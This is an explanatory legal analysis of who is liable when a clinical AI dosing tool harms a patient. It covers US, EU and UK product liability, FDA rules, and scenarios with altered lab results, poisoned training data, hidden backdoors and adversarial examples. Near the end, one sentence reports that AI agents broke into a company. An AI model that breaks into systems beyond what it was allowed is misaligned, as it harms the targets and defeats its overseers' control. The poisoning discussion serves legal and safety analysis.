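*Title 49, § 44721* of the U.S. Code requires the government to agree to indemnify an aviation chart publisher for claims over a faulty flight procedure if the FAA prescribed the procedure, the publisher depicted it accurately, and the fault was not obvious. The FAA regulation *§ 15.101 Applicability* extends this protection to data displayed on cockpit screens, and *§ 15.113 Indemnification agreements* covers reasonable legal fees as well as compensatory damages.

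Medical software vendors have no equivalent of the aviation rule. A vendor that pays for an error in a hospital's data must try to recover the money under its contract or ordinary tort law. The aviation rule would be a sensible model if Congress wanted one, because it keeps the publisher responsible for errors it should have noticed. Under a similar rule, a vendor would be responsible for missing an obviously wrong value, such as a creatinine of 265 milligrams per deciliter, but not an incorrect value that looks plausible, such as 1.0.

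*Brocklesby* is most useful to a patient harmed by the poisoned model. The vendor took records from someone else, turned them into dosing advice and sold the result to many hospitals, with the same flaw in every copy. The vendor would struggle to escape liability by showing that a stranger had written the false records.

The altered-result case is further from *Brocklesby* because the dosing tool received the false 1.0 after it left the vendor, whereas Jeppesen's chart already contained the error when it left the company. Strict liability covers defects that exist when a product leaves the maker, so the patient has to identify a defect in the tool itself, such as the lack of any check on incoming results.

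### Recent rulings on AI as a product

Courts have become more willing to treat software as a product, mostly in lawsuits over apps. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, described three approaches in an April 2026 post on a blog for defense lawyers. In one, a federal court in California hearing litigation over social media addiction asked whether each feature of the platforms resembled something tangible. Under that approach, the patient could compare the missing trend check to a missing safety lock on a machine.

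A federal court in Florida treated the whole Grindr dating app as a product, partly because the company had designed and mass-marketed it for profit. Lanphear objects that books and newspapers are also designed and mass-marketed for profit. Other courts allow claims about how software functions but dismiss claims about its expressive content.

The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and his mother sued, claiming the app was defectively designed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that software is not a tangible good. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it.

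*Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) discusses an important limit of the ruling. The judge treated the app as a product only to the extent that the alleged defects came from its design and not from the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge declined to let the defendants appeal the ruling early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

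Vendor liability remained unsettled in 2026. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI, which faces consolidated lawsuits, has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service." If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail. Companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* takes that position but notes that the judge in *Garcia* was not ready to accept it so early in the case.

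The free-speech argument seems weaker for a dosing tool than for a chatbot, since a dose calculated for one patient is more like a compass reading than a conversation. The service argument could be stronger if the vendor had built the tool specifically for this hospital. In another Jeppesen case, *Saloomey*, a federal appeals court suggested that data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements" might not be a product. A vendor that sells the same tool to 200 hospitals could not easily use that exception.

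A patient suing in late 2026 therefore has a reasonable chance of persuading a trial judge that the tool is a product, especially if the complaint concerns a missing check rather than the wording of a recommendation. The reluctance Mello and Guha found among courts predates *Garcia*, but *Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts.

### A safer design for the dosing tool

*Fluor v. Jeppesen*, another crash case, involved a hill that the publisher itself, Jeppesen, had left off its chart. In December 1972, a plane struck the 2,257-foot hill near Adirondack Airport in New York at about 2,140 feet. The chart did show a nearby hill of 1,991 feet, which the plane would have cleared. The jury found that the crew had been negligent and Jeppesen had not.

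In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), a California appeals court reversed the judgment because the trial judge hadn't let the jury consider strict liability. Justice Gates explained that a careful maker can still sell a defective design. Under California law, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can instead show that the design contributed to the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

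A California jury weighs a design's benefits against its risks by considering how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would be. Most other states put the burden of proof on the plaintiff. Under the Third Restatement, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

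The obvious alternative for the dosing tool is a trend check, which would have compared the 1.0 with the earlier result of 3.0 and paused the order for a full dose until somebody confirmed the 1.0.

Suppose each hospital uses the tool for 4,000 orders a year. If 63% of patients have an earlier result and 10% of those results fall outside the limits, as in the Barcelona study, the tool pauses

4,000 × 0.63 × 0.10 = 252 times a year

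or about five times a week. If each pause takes five minutes of a physician's time at $4 a minute, the annual cost is 252 × $20 = $5,040 per hospital. For a vendor with 200 hospital customers that spends $100,000 building the check, the total cost in the first year is

200 × $5,040 + $100,000 = $1,108,000

At a loss of $2,000,000 per injury, the check is worthwhile if it prevents more than 0.55 injuries a year across all 200 hospitals, or about one injury per 1.4 million orders.

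Nobody knows whether attackers alter kidney results that often, and the patient's lawyer should not rest the argument on attacks. The same check catches many accidental errors, such as samples labeled with the wrong patient's name. Most of those errors would not lead to a bleed, but across 800,000 orders a year, a few plausibly could. A jury can count all the injuries a safer design would prevent, including those caused by accidental errors.

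The check also carries medical risks. Many of the 252 pauses would involve patients whose kidneys really had changed, and delaying a blood thinner can allow a clot to form. Physicians who see too many false alarms also learn to dismiss them. Jeppesen raised a similar concern about overcrowded charts in *Fluor*. Gates accepted that clutter can be dangerous, but found no sign that clutter would have prevented Jeppesen from adding one hill. The vendor could likewise limit pauses to cases where a fall in creatinine would raise the dose.

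Courts have little precedent on whether software must check its inputs. Obloy and Sharetts-Sullivan described a fishing boat, the *Hoop op Zegen*, that ran onto a sandbank in 1987 while its skipper relied on an electronic chart set to the wrong scale. The system gave no warning. They considered it debatable whether a design without "sanity checks" is defective, but predicted that once software could catch errors that people miss, a court would find it negligent to leave the checks out.

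A jury could reasonably find the dosing tool defective on these figures, at least if the tool had access to the earlier result of 3.0. If the patient was new to the hospital, a trend check would have had no earlier result to compare, so omitting it did not cause the injury. The patient would then need to propose another design, such as one that requires a digital signature or confirms the result with the laboratory's system. Those designs are feasible only if the laboratory's software supports them, which gives the vendor a better defense.

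The trend check may not help in the unit-error variant either, if the earlier results came through the same faulty feed. A better alternative would be a setup routine that keeps the system from starting until a known test result has passed through the feed correctly. In the poisoned-model variant, the vendor could have added a fixed rule, separate from the model, that blocks a full dose whenever creatinine is above a set level. Such a rule costs little and would have worked even if no one had found the planted records.

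A design can also be defective when the data is correct. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, the chart's figures were accurate, but its two views of the same approach appeared to use the same scale when they did not. A vendor whose dosing screen displays "full dose" in large type and hides the creatinine value would be open to a similar claim.

### Warnings to physicians and hospitals

A manufacturer must warn about dangers that it knew or should have known about when it sold the product. The vendor knew that its tool could not tell a genuine result from an altered one. An adequate warning would say so and tell physicians to confirm any unexpected change with the laboratory. A general statement that the physician makes the final decision would probably be inadequate, because it doesn't tell the physician what to look for.

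Hogan Lovells points out that vendors have to disclose the limits and known failures of an AI tool without exaggerating the risk or making the tool less useful. If a manual lists 80 possible errors, few physicians will remember the one about altered results.

Under the learned-intermediary rule, which most states follow for prescription drugs and many medical devices, a maker that adequately warns the physician does not also have to warn the patient. The rule suits the dosing tool because the patient never uses it and the physician decides whether to follow it. The rule doesn't excuse a vendor that gave the physician a poor warning. It also fits badly when a chatbot advises a patient directly.

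Warning the physician may not be enough. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it. The reasoning applies well to data feeds, because a hospital can install signature checks and test a conversion factor when a physician can't. If a vendor warns only the hospital, however, the warning may stay with the technology department and never reach the physician who approves the dose.

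The patient must also prove that a better warning would have prevented the injury. This is possible when the chart shows an earlier 3.0, because a physician warned to distrust sudden falls might have called the laboratory. If the patient has no earlier result, even a physician who remembered the warning would have had no reason to suspect the 1.0. The patient would then do better to argue that the hospital, if properly warned, would have required signed results.

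A warning doesn't automatically excuse an unsafe design. If the vendor could have built a trend check at modest cost, a line in the manual telling physicians to check trends themselves is a weak substitute. Lanphear notes that courts have been skeptical when a company warns users against relying on a product it designed for them to rely on.

### FDA review and preemption

The vendor may argue that federal law prevents the patient from suing. Under the preemption clause in federal device law, states cannot impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal requirements for a medical device. The Supreme Court treats tort liability as a state requirement. How much this helps the vendor depends on how its tool reached the market.

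The highest-risk devices go through premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the FDA reviews evidence that the device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this approval blocks most state claims about a device's design or warnings. A patient can still sue if the vendor broke the federal requirements, for example by removing a trend check that was part of the approved design.

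Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed design claims over a device cleared this way, because the FDA had compared it with an older device and not required any particular design. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 for a premarket approval. Preemption would therefore do little to protect the maker of a dosing tool with 510(k) clearance.

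New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can reach the market through the FDA's De Novo classification. The FDA often sets specific conditions for these devices, and a vendor could argue that the conditions preempt state claims on the same subject. Courts have rarely ruled on this argument.

Some software for clinicians needs no FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's test results, and support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

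A tool that shows the creatinine value and the dosing rule it used might qualify. The FDA was previously strict about software that gives a single specific recommendation, but in January 2026 it relaxed its guidance for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. A model that calculates doses in a way no physician can follow would have more trouble meeting the last condition. In the altered-result case, the physician could review the tool's reasoning and still not learn that the 1.0 was false.

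A vendor that uses the exemption avoids the cost of FDA review but gives up any preemption defense based on that review. Lanphear warns that plaintiffs may tell juries that the vendor chose to avoid scrutiny. But patients can't sue directly over that choice, because only the government can enforce the federal device statute.

A vendor can't always use FDA clearance as evidence in its defense. In litigation over surgical mesh, a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) clearance from the jury. The clearance showed mainly that the mesh resembled an older product, and the judge thought the jury might mistake it for proof of safety.

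### Cybersecurity duties under section 524B

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect in March 2023. It covers "cyber devices," which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. A company applying to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also supply security updates, list the device's software components, and have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure.

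A cloud-based dosing tool that counts as a medical device would almost certainly be a cyber device. It is less clear whether the laboratory feed is a related system. The FDA's guidance counts a manufacturer's own connections to hospital networks as related systems, but the feed in the altered-result case belongs to the records company. The patient would argue that the vendor controlled at least the point where its tool accepted the data.

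The FDA's guidance is more useful to the patient on that point because it recommends that devices verify the integrity of incoming data to detect changes made in transit. The dosing tool failed to make roughly this check. FDA guidance isn't legally binding and section 524B gives patients no right to sue, but in many states a jury could consider both as evidence of what a reasonable design includes. If the tool is exempt decision-support software, section 524B doesn't apply, and the vendor will argue that the guidance was written for other products.

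### The vendor's best arguments

A vendor can truthfully argue that nobody knows how to build a model free of adversarial examples. If no such model exists, the patient cannot point to one as a safer design. This would be a strong defense in a case about invisible noise added to an X-ray, provided the vendor had used the available protections. It doesn't answer the claim in the altered-result case, because a trend check or signature check works outside the model and doesn't require one that is harder to fool.

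A vendor can also argue that the industry had no agreed standard to follow. This was true in 2018, when *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, was an early study of who might be liable for attacks on AI. A tool sold that year should be judged mainly by what was feasible then. The defense is weaker for a cloud-based tool that the vendor has updated every month since, because the patient can argue that each update was a new chance to add the missing check.

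A vendor can no longer claim that nobody has told the industry to consider corrupted inputs. ANSI/AAMI SW96, published in 2023, is a standard for managing security risks in medical devices. In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a detailed classification of attacks on AI, with possible defenses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning among the threats that makers should address. But none of them specifies that a dosing tool should compare each creatinine result with the previous one, so experts would still disagree about what such a tool needs.

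In the altered-result case, the vendor's strongest argument is that the hospital controlled the data feed. The hospital chose the records company, and the vendor may have had no right to inspect that company's security. If the contract required the hospital to supply signed results and the hospital turned off the signature check, a jury might well blame the hospital alone.

That argument is less convincing if the vendor never offered a signature check. Makers must design for foreseeable use, and Gates wrote in *Fluor* that this includes some misuse by users and "third parties". False laboratory values are foreseeable, since laboratories produce them by accident every day. The vendor also decided what its tool would accept, though it did not control the feed. It could still argue that the intruder's crime was a superseding cause, but it could not make that argument about the unit error.

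### The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

Two bills in Congress, the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act, would change these rules in opposite directions. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. It is uncertain whether they will be reintroduced in the same form, because Cynthia Lummis, who sponsored the RISE Act, and Dick Durbin, a lead sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, are leaving the Senate.

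Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil liability when a professional such as a physician uses their product to serve a client or patient. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model was trained and tested, what it is for and how it can fail, and keep that information current. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

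The argument for the bill is that a trained professional who knows a tool's limits can judge better than a distant developer whether the tool's advice suits a particular patient. Developers would gain legal certainty, and physicians would get information that vendors now often withhold. In the poisoned-model variant, that information would help if it showed that nobody had tested the tool on patients with failing kidneys.

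Disclosure would help the physician much less in the altered-result case. The vendor could state that its tool does not verify incoming results and then be immune from a claim that it should have, while the physician would still see only a normal 1.0. If Congress adopted both the RISE Act and the liability shield the AMA wants for physicians without reconciling them, a patient might have no claim against either the vendor or the physician. The RISE Act protects the vendor because the physician is supposed to exercise judgment, and the AMA's proposal protects the physician because the vendor built the tool.

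Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. Patients would no longer have to argue about whether software counts as a product, and the answer would not vary from state to state.

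*A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) makes a broader case for this approach but does not discuss the bill. Judges extended product liability to cars and mass-produced goods partly by asking who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and Sharkey thinks they can do the same for systems that keep learning after their release. Lawsuits also reveal information about new risks, which regulators can use to write better rules. Such information would be particularly useful for corrupted inputs, because courts have decided so few cases.

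The main argument against the bill is that liability without proof of carelessness could discourage companies from offering useful tools. Sneed acknowledged in *Winter* that strict liability may inhibit innovation, but considered that drawback acceptable for ordinary products. Whether it is acceptable for medical AI depends on how many patients the tools help, which varies widely between tools. In April 2026, Lanphear thought Congress was unlikely to pass the bill.

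Even if the bill passed and the dosing tool counted as a product, the patient in the altered-result case would still have to prove that the tool was defective. A jury would have to decide whether it should have had a trend check.

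## Vendor liability in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries that defective products cause. Patients there will soon no longer have to persuade a court that a cloud-based dosing tool is a product, as patients who sue the vendor in the United States must. They will still have to prove a defect, and in the altered-result case that depends largely on who ran the data feed.

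### Which products and countries the new rules cover

Member states must have national laws implementing the new directive in place by December 9, 2026. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8. The original text said December 9, but a correction changed the date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which covers movable goods and electricity and doesn't mention software.

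A dosing tool that went on sale in 2024 therefore falls under the old rules at first. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the starting date may bring a product under the new rules. Product safety law often determines what counts as substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. Extending the tool to a second blood thinner might meet that test, but monthly bug fixes wouldn't.

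In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German parliament passed its law in October and that it applies from December 9. In Austria, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

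The delay matters because a patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. In some circumstances, a patient who loses out because of the delay can sue the state.

An American vendor can be liable even if it has no European office. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim from the company that imported the product or from the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU.

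### Software and information

The numbered recitals in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) help courts interpret its articles. Recital 13 treats software as a product however the customer receives it, including through the cloud, but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book.

The European Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the 1985 directive in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for joint pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

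A creatinine result is also information, so the false 1.0 cannot itself be a defective product. The vendor might argue that *Krone* also covers the tool's recommendation, because "full dose" is only advice. That argument looks weak, because recital 13 classes AI systems as software, treats their developers as manufacturers and states that software can cause damage when it runs.

In the poisoned-model variant, the planted dosing records are information too, and the curator who published them free of charge is probably outside the directive. The directive does cover the vendor, because it turned the records into software and sold it. Similarly, under Recital 15, a company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

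The liability of a business that sells training data is less certain. The directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. A patient could argue that purchased records are an intangible component of the model. The model's vendor would probably welcome that argument, because the data seller could then share liability, but it is hard to reconcile with the directive's exclusion of information.

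### Who controls the data feed

The false result reached the tool through a feed, and the directive treats some feeds differently from the data they carry. It defines a "related service" as a digital service that a product needs to perform at least one of its functions. Recital 17's examples include the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The laboratory feed fits this definition well, because the tool cannot calculate a dose automatically until a creatinine result arrives.

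A related service counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer is then liable for defects in it. The manufacturer has control if it supplies or connects the service itself, or if it authorizes or consents to someone else doing so. Under recital 18, it also has control if it presents another company's service as part of its own product. It does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not forbidding a service.

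Suppose first that the vendor sells the dosing tool and the feed as one package and hires the records company to run the feed. An intruder gets in through an administrator's account that still has its default password. The patient can argue that the feed was defective because it was easy to break into, and that the vendor is liable for that defect even if the dosing software worked perfectly. This argument doesn't depend on whether the tool should have had a trend check. The records company may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

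If the hospital arranged the feed, as in the original altered-result case, and the vendor only published technical instructions for connecting to its tool, then the feed is outside the vendor's control and the vendor is not responsible for the default password. To recover from the vendor, the patient must find a defect in the tool itself, such as that it accepts unsigned results. This claim is much harder to win, even though the injury and the intrusion are the same.

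The patient's claim against the records company also becomes less certain if the hospital arranged the feed, because the directive does not apply to services as such. If the company developed the software that runs the feed, that software may itself be a product. The hospital could even be a manufacturer, because the definition includes an organization that develops a product for its own use, and recital 26 extends the rules to products made for publicly funded services. A hospital whose own programmers wrote an insecure feed might therefore face strict liability for it. If no product claim works, the patient can still claim under the GDPR or national negligence law.

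Many arrangements fall between these two. A vendor has probably authorized the connection if it tests and approves each hospital's feed before switching on the tool, but probably hasn't if it only publishes a list of compatible feeds. Inspecting a feed's security can therefore expose a vendor to more liability than ignoring it. Ignoring security is also risky, because a court assessing the tool must consider how other connected products could foreseeably affect it.

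In the unit-error variant, the outcome depends on whose technician entered the wrong conversion factor. If the vendor's staff connected the laboratory, the connection was within the vendor's control. If the hospital's staff did it, the patient would have to argue that the vendor's installation instructions were inadequate or that the vendor should have built in a test with a known result.

### What makes the tool defective

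Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular patient or hospital expected. According to Recital 30, some products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, create especially high expectations. A tool that sets doses of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding should be close to that category.

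Unlike the rule in most American states, Article 7 does not require the patient to propose a reasonable alternative design. A patient would still want to show that a trend check was available and affordable, because people can more easily expect a safeguard that other vendors already provide. A patient with no earlier result to compare could instead argue that a dosing tool should not act on a number without confirming where it came from.

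The vendor's marketing could help the patient. Article 7 takes into account whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. If the vendor sold the tool as protection against dosing errors, the patient can argue that it failed to provide that protection. The vendor would reply that the tool's purpose is to calculate doses and that it did so correctly.

Warnings protect a vendor less in the EU than in the United States. Under recital 31, a manufacturer cannot make an otherwise defective product safe just by listing every conceivable side effect. A court would consider a line in the manual telling physicians to confirm unexpected results, but that line would not settle the claim. The recital also treats lapses of concentration as foreseeable use, so a vendor takes a risk by assuming that a physician who approves 30 orders a day will examine each number closely.

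Article 7 includes "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" among the circumstances a court must weigh, and recital 32 confirms that a security weakness can make a product defective. A successful attack does not prove such a weakness. Suppose the tool checked digital signatures properly, but the intruder stole the laboratory's secret key and signed the false 1.0 with it. The tool would have done what people could reasonably expect, so the patient would probably lose against the vendor. In the Bulgarian tax case, the European Court of Justice similarly held that the theft of data in a break-in did not by itself show that the agency's security was inadequate.

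A later improvement isn't proof either. If the vendor adds a trend check in 2028, that alone does not make the 2027 version defective.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury and for the loss or corruption of private data, but not for data used for professional purposes. The hospital used the changed creatinine result professionally, so nobody can claim for its corruption, only for the bleed. The hospital cannot use the directive to recover the $300,000 it spent rechecking other patients' results. Of the patient's $2,000,000, the directive covers the financial losses in full, but compensation for pain depends on national law.

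### Defects that appear after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defense suited products that the maker could not change after sale, such as kettles. Article 11(2) removes the defense if the defect comes from software, a related service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

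Suppose researchers discover in March 2027 that the tool's connection can be made to accept results from an unauthorized sender. The vendor doesn't fix the weakness, and an intruder exploits it in June. The vendor cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the weakness when the hospital signed up in January. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a vendor that leaves a dangerous weakness unfixed must pay for the resulting injuries.

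Recital 51 makes an exception for updates that the manufacturer supplied and the product's owner did not install. A vendor whose software runs on the hospital's own computers could use that exception. The vendor of a cloud-based tool usually can't, because it installs the updates itself.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11(1)(e) lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a vendor cannot use this defence merely because it hadn't read the research on data poisoning. The test also covers knowledge that emerges while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so a vendor that still updates its tool in 2030 will be judged by the knowledge accessible in 2030.

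This defense should fail in the poisoned-model variant. Even if nobody could have found the planted records, the vendor could have discovered the dangerous behavior by asking the model for a few doses for patients with failing kidneys. A hidden backdoor is a harder case, because ordinary testing never includes the attacker's trigger.

Courts have disagreed about dangers that a maker knows about in general but cannot find in a particular item. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defense to a bottler whose mineral water bottle had exploded and injured a child. The bottler could not have detected the hairline crack, but the court refused the defense because the industry knew that such cracks occurred. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defense from a blood bank that had supplied blood carrying HIV, because no test could have found the virus so soon after the donor's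 infection.

If courts follow the German reasoning, a vendor that knows attackers can poison training data could not defend itself by arguing that it failed to find the poison. The vendor would answer that the German case concerned a manufacturing fault in one bottle, while a backdoor is in every copy of the model. Both rulings interpreted laws based on the 1985 directive, which had a similar defense. The European Court of Justice may eventually have to choose.

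The defense also varies by country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine states that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland has never had the defense and does not plan to add it. A patient harmed by an undetectable backdoor would therefore be better off suing under Finnish law than German law.

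### Harm that another person helped to cause

Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The 1985 directive had the same rule, and Recital 55 now explicitly applies the rule to an attacker who exploits a product's security weakness.

If the dosing tool is defective, the vendor therefore owes the patient the whole $2,000,000, even though a criminal changed the number. The same is true if the physician overlooked an earlier 3.0 on the chart or the hospital chose a careless records company. The vendor can try to recover part of the money from them under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the result. Article 15 also prevents the vendor from limiting its liability to the patient by contract.

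The patient must prove that the product was defective before any of this applies. Recital 55 gives the example of a weakness that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and some weaknesses do not. A vendor with no control over the data feed has a much better defense if it proves that its tool was reasonably safe than if it blames the intruder.

A court can reduce the award if the injured person was at fault. A hospital patient who took the prescribed tablet was not at fault, so the rule is more relevant to people who manage their own devices, such as someone with diabetes who ignored a recall notice or never installed a safety update for a glucose sensor.

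### The AI Act's rules on robustness

A patient's claim would be stronger if a law specifically required AI tools to withstand bad data, and Article 15 of the AI Act comes close to doing so. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their output. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples.

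Article 15 explicitly lists the attack used in the poisoned-model variant, and its language about errors and inconsistencies fits the unit error. Whether it covers the altered result is less clear, because the model read the 1.0 correctly. The patient would have to argue that accepting unauthenticated results is a weakness that the intruder exploited.

Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, so proving a breach of Article 15 could greatly help a patient's case. Patients can't rely on such a breach yet because the delay that postponed hospitals' duties under the Act to August 2, 2028, also applies to vendors. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave the changes its final approval in June.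 Tools already on sale when the rules start will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, and the pending reform of medical device law could exempt medical devices from most of the rules.

For nearly twenty months, then, vendors in the EU will face strict liability for unsafe medical AI without a binding AI-specific rule on what robustness requires. The existing medical device regulation partly fills the gap by requiring manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the security measures needed to run it. A patient could already rely on those duties, but they are general and include no specific requirement to compare one creatinine result with another.

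### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most connected products, but recital 25 excludes products covered by the medical device regulations, on the ground that those regulations already address cybersecurity. The dosing tool would therefore normally fall outside the act.

If the records company sells the feed as general-purpose software for moving data between computers, the feed is probably not a medical device, and the act would apply to it. The act requires such software, among other things, to protect stored and transmitted data against unauthorized changes and to report corruption. The intruder in the altered-result case made that kind of change. A patient who proved that the feed software did not meet this requirement would have a good argument that it was defective.

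This requirement takes effect on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities when attackers are exploiting a weakness in their products, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Those reports could later help a patient show when a company learned of a problem. The act doesn't give patients compensation, but its recital 31 describes the product liability directive as complementary and mentions missing security updates as a possible basis for a claim.

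A records company that only runs a cloud service for the hospital, without supplying a product, may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU regulates larger cloud providers under a separate cybersecurity directive.

### The dispute over an AI liability directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped injured people prove claims of carelessness against companies that develop or use AI, mainly by giving them access to evidence and having courts presume that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

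Members of the European Parliament debated reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules on October 22, 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people would call dangerous junk and blame on its manufacturer. She wants a new law that also covers AI testing and development. Concern about these stages grew after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face that summer.

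Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member who led the Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, said the act already gives the EU a full rulebook. A week earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had repeatedly called the act sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But Axel Voss, a German center-right member, was among those who see gaps in the law, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir.

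The AI Act is inadequate for an injured patient because it gives no right to compensation and its most relevant duties do not yet apply. Opponents of a new law have a better argument in the product liability directive, which already gives patients a strict liability claim against the maker of a defective AI tool. A second set of rules would add costs for companies and might help few additional patients.

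The product liability directive leaves gaps. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and it usually doesn't apply to a company that is still testing a system, because the system has not yet been placed on the market. It also doesn't help a patient harmed because a hospital carelessly managed the data feed to a reasonably safe tool, unless the feed itself is a defective product. That patient must prove carelessness under national law, and the withdrawn proposal was meant to make such claims easier.

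But the 2022 text would probably not have helped in the altered-result case, because its recitals excluded harm that follows from a human decision when the AI only provided advice. The physician approved the dose, so the patient's lawyers would have had to show that the approval was not a real decision. Members who want to protect hospital patients would need a broader law than the one the Commission withdrew.

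### The United Kingdom

The UK implemented the 1985 directive in Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and kept that law after leaving the EU. The act makes producers strictly liable for damage caused "wholly or partly" by a defect, so an intruder's involvement does not excuse a vendor whose product was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

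The patient's main difficulty would be the act's definition of a product, which covers "goods or electricity". The act applies to an infusion pump as a whole, including the software inside it, but a cloud-based dosing tool has no physical form. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a judge in the Court of Appeal suggested that a disk containing a program counts as goods but that the program alone does not. The remark concerned a different statute and was not needed to decide the case, but it is the natural starting point for a vendor's defense.

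English law is more generous to patients on undiscoverable defects. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew about the risk but, for part of the period, could not screen for the virus. The High Court held the blood authority strictly liable, reasoning that once a producer knows about a danger, its inability to find that danger in a particular bag of blood is no defense. A poisoned model is a reasonable parallel, provided the patient can first show that the model is a product.

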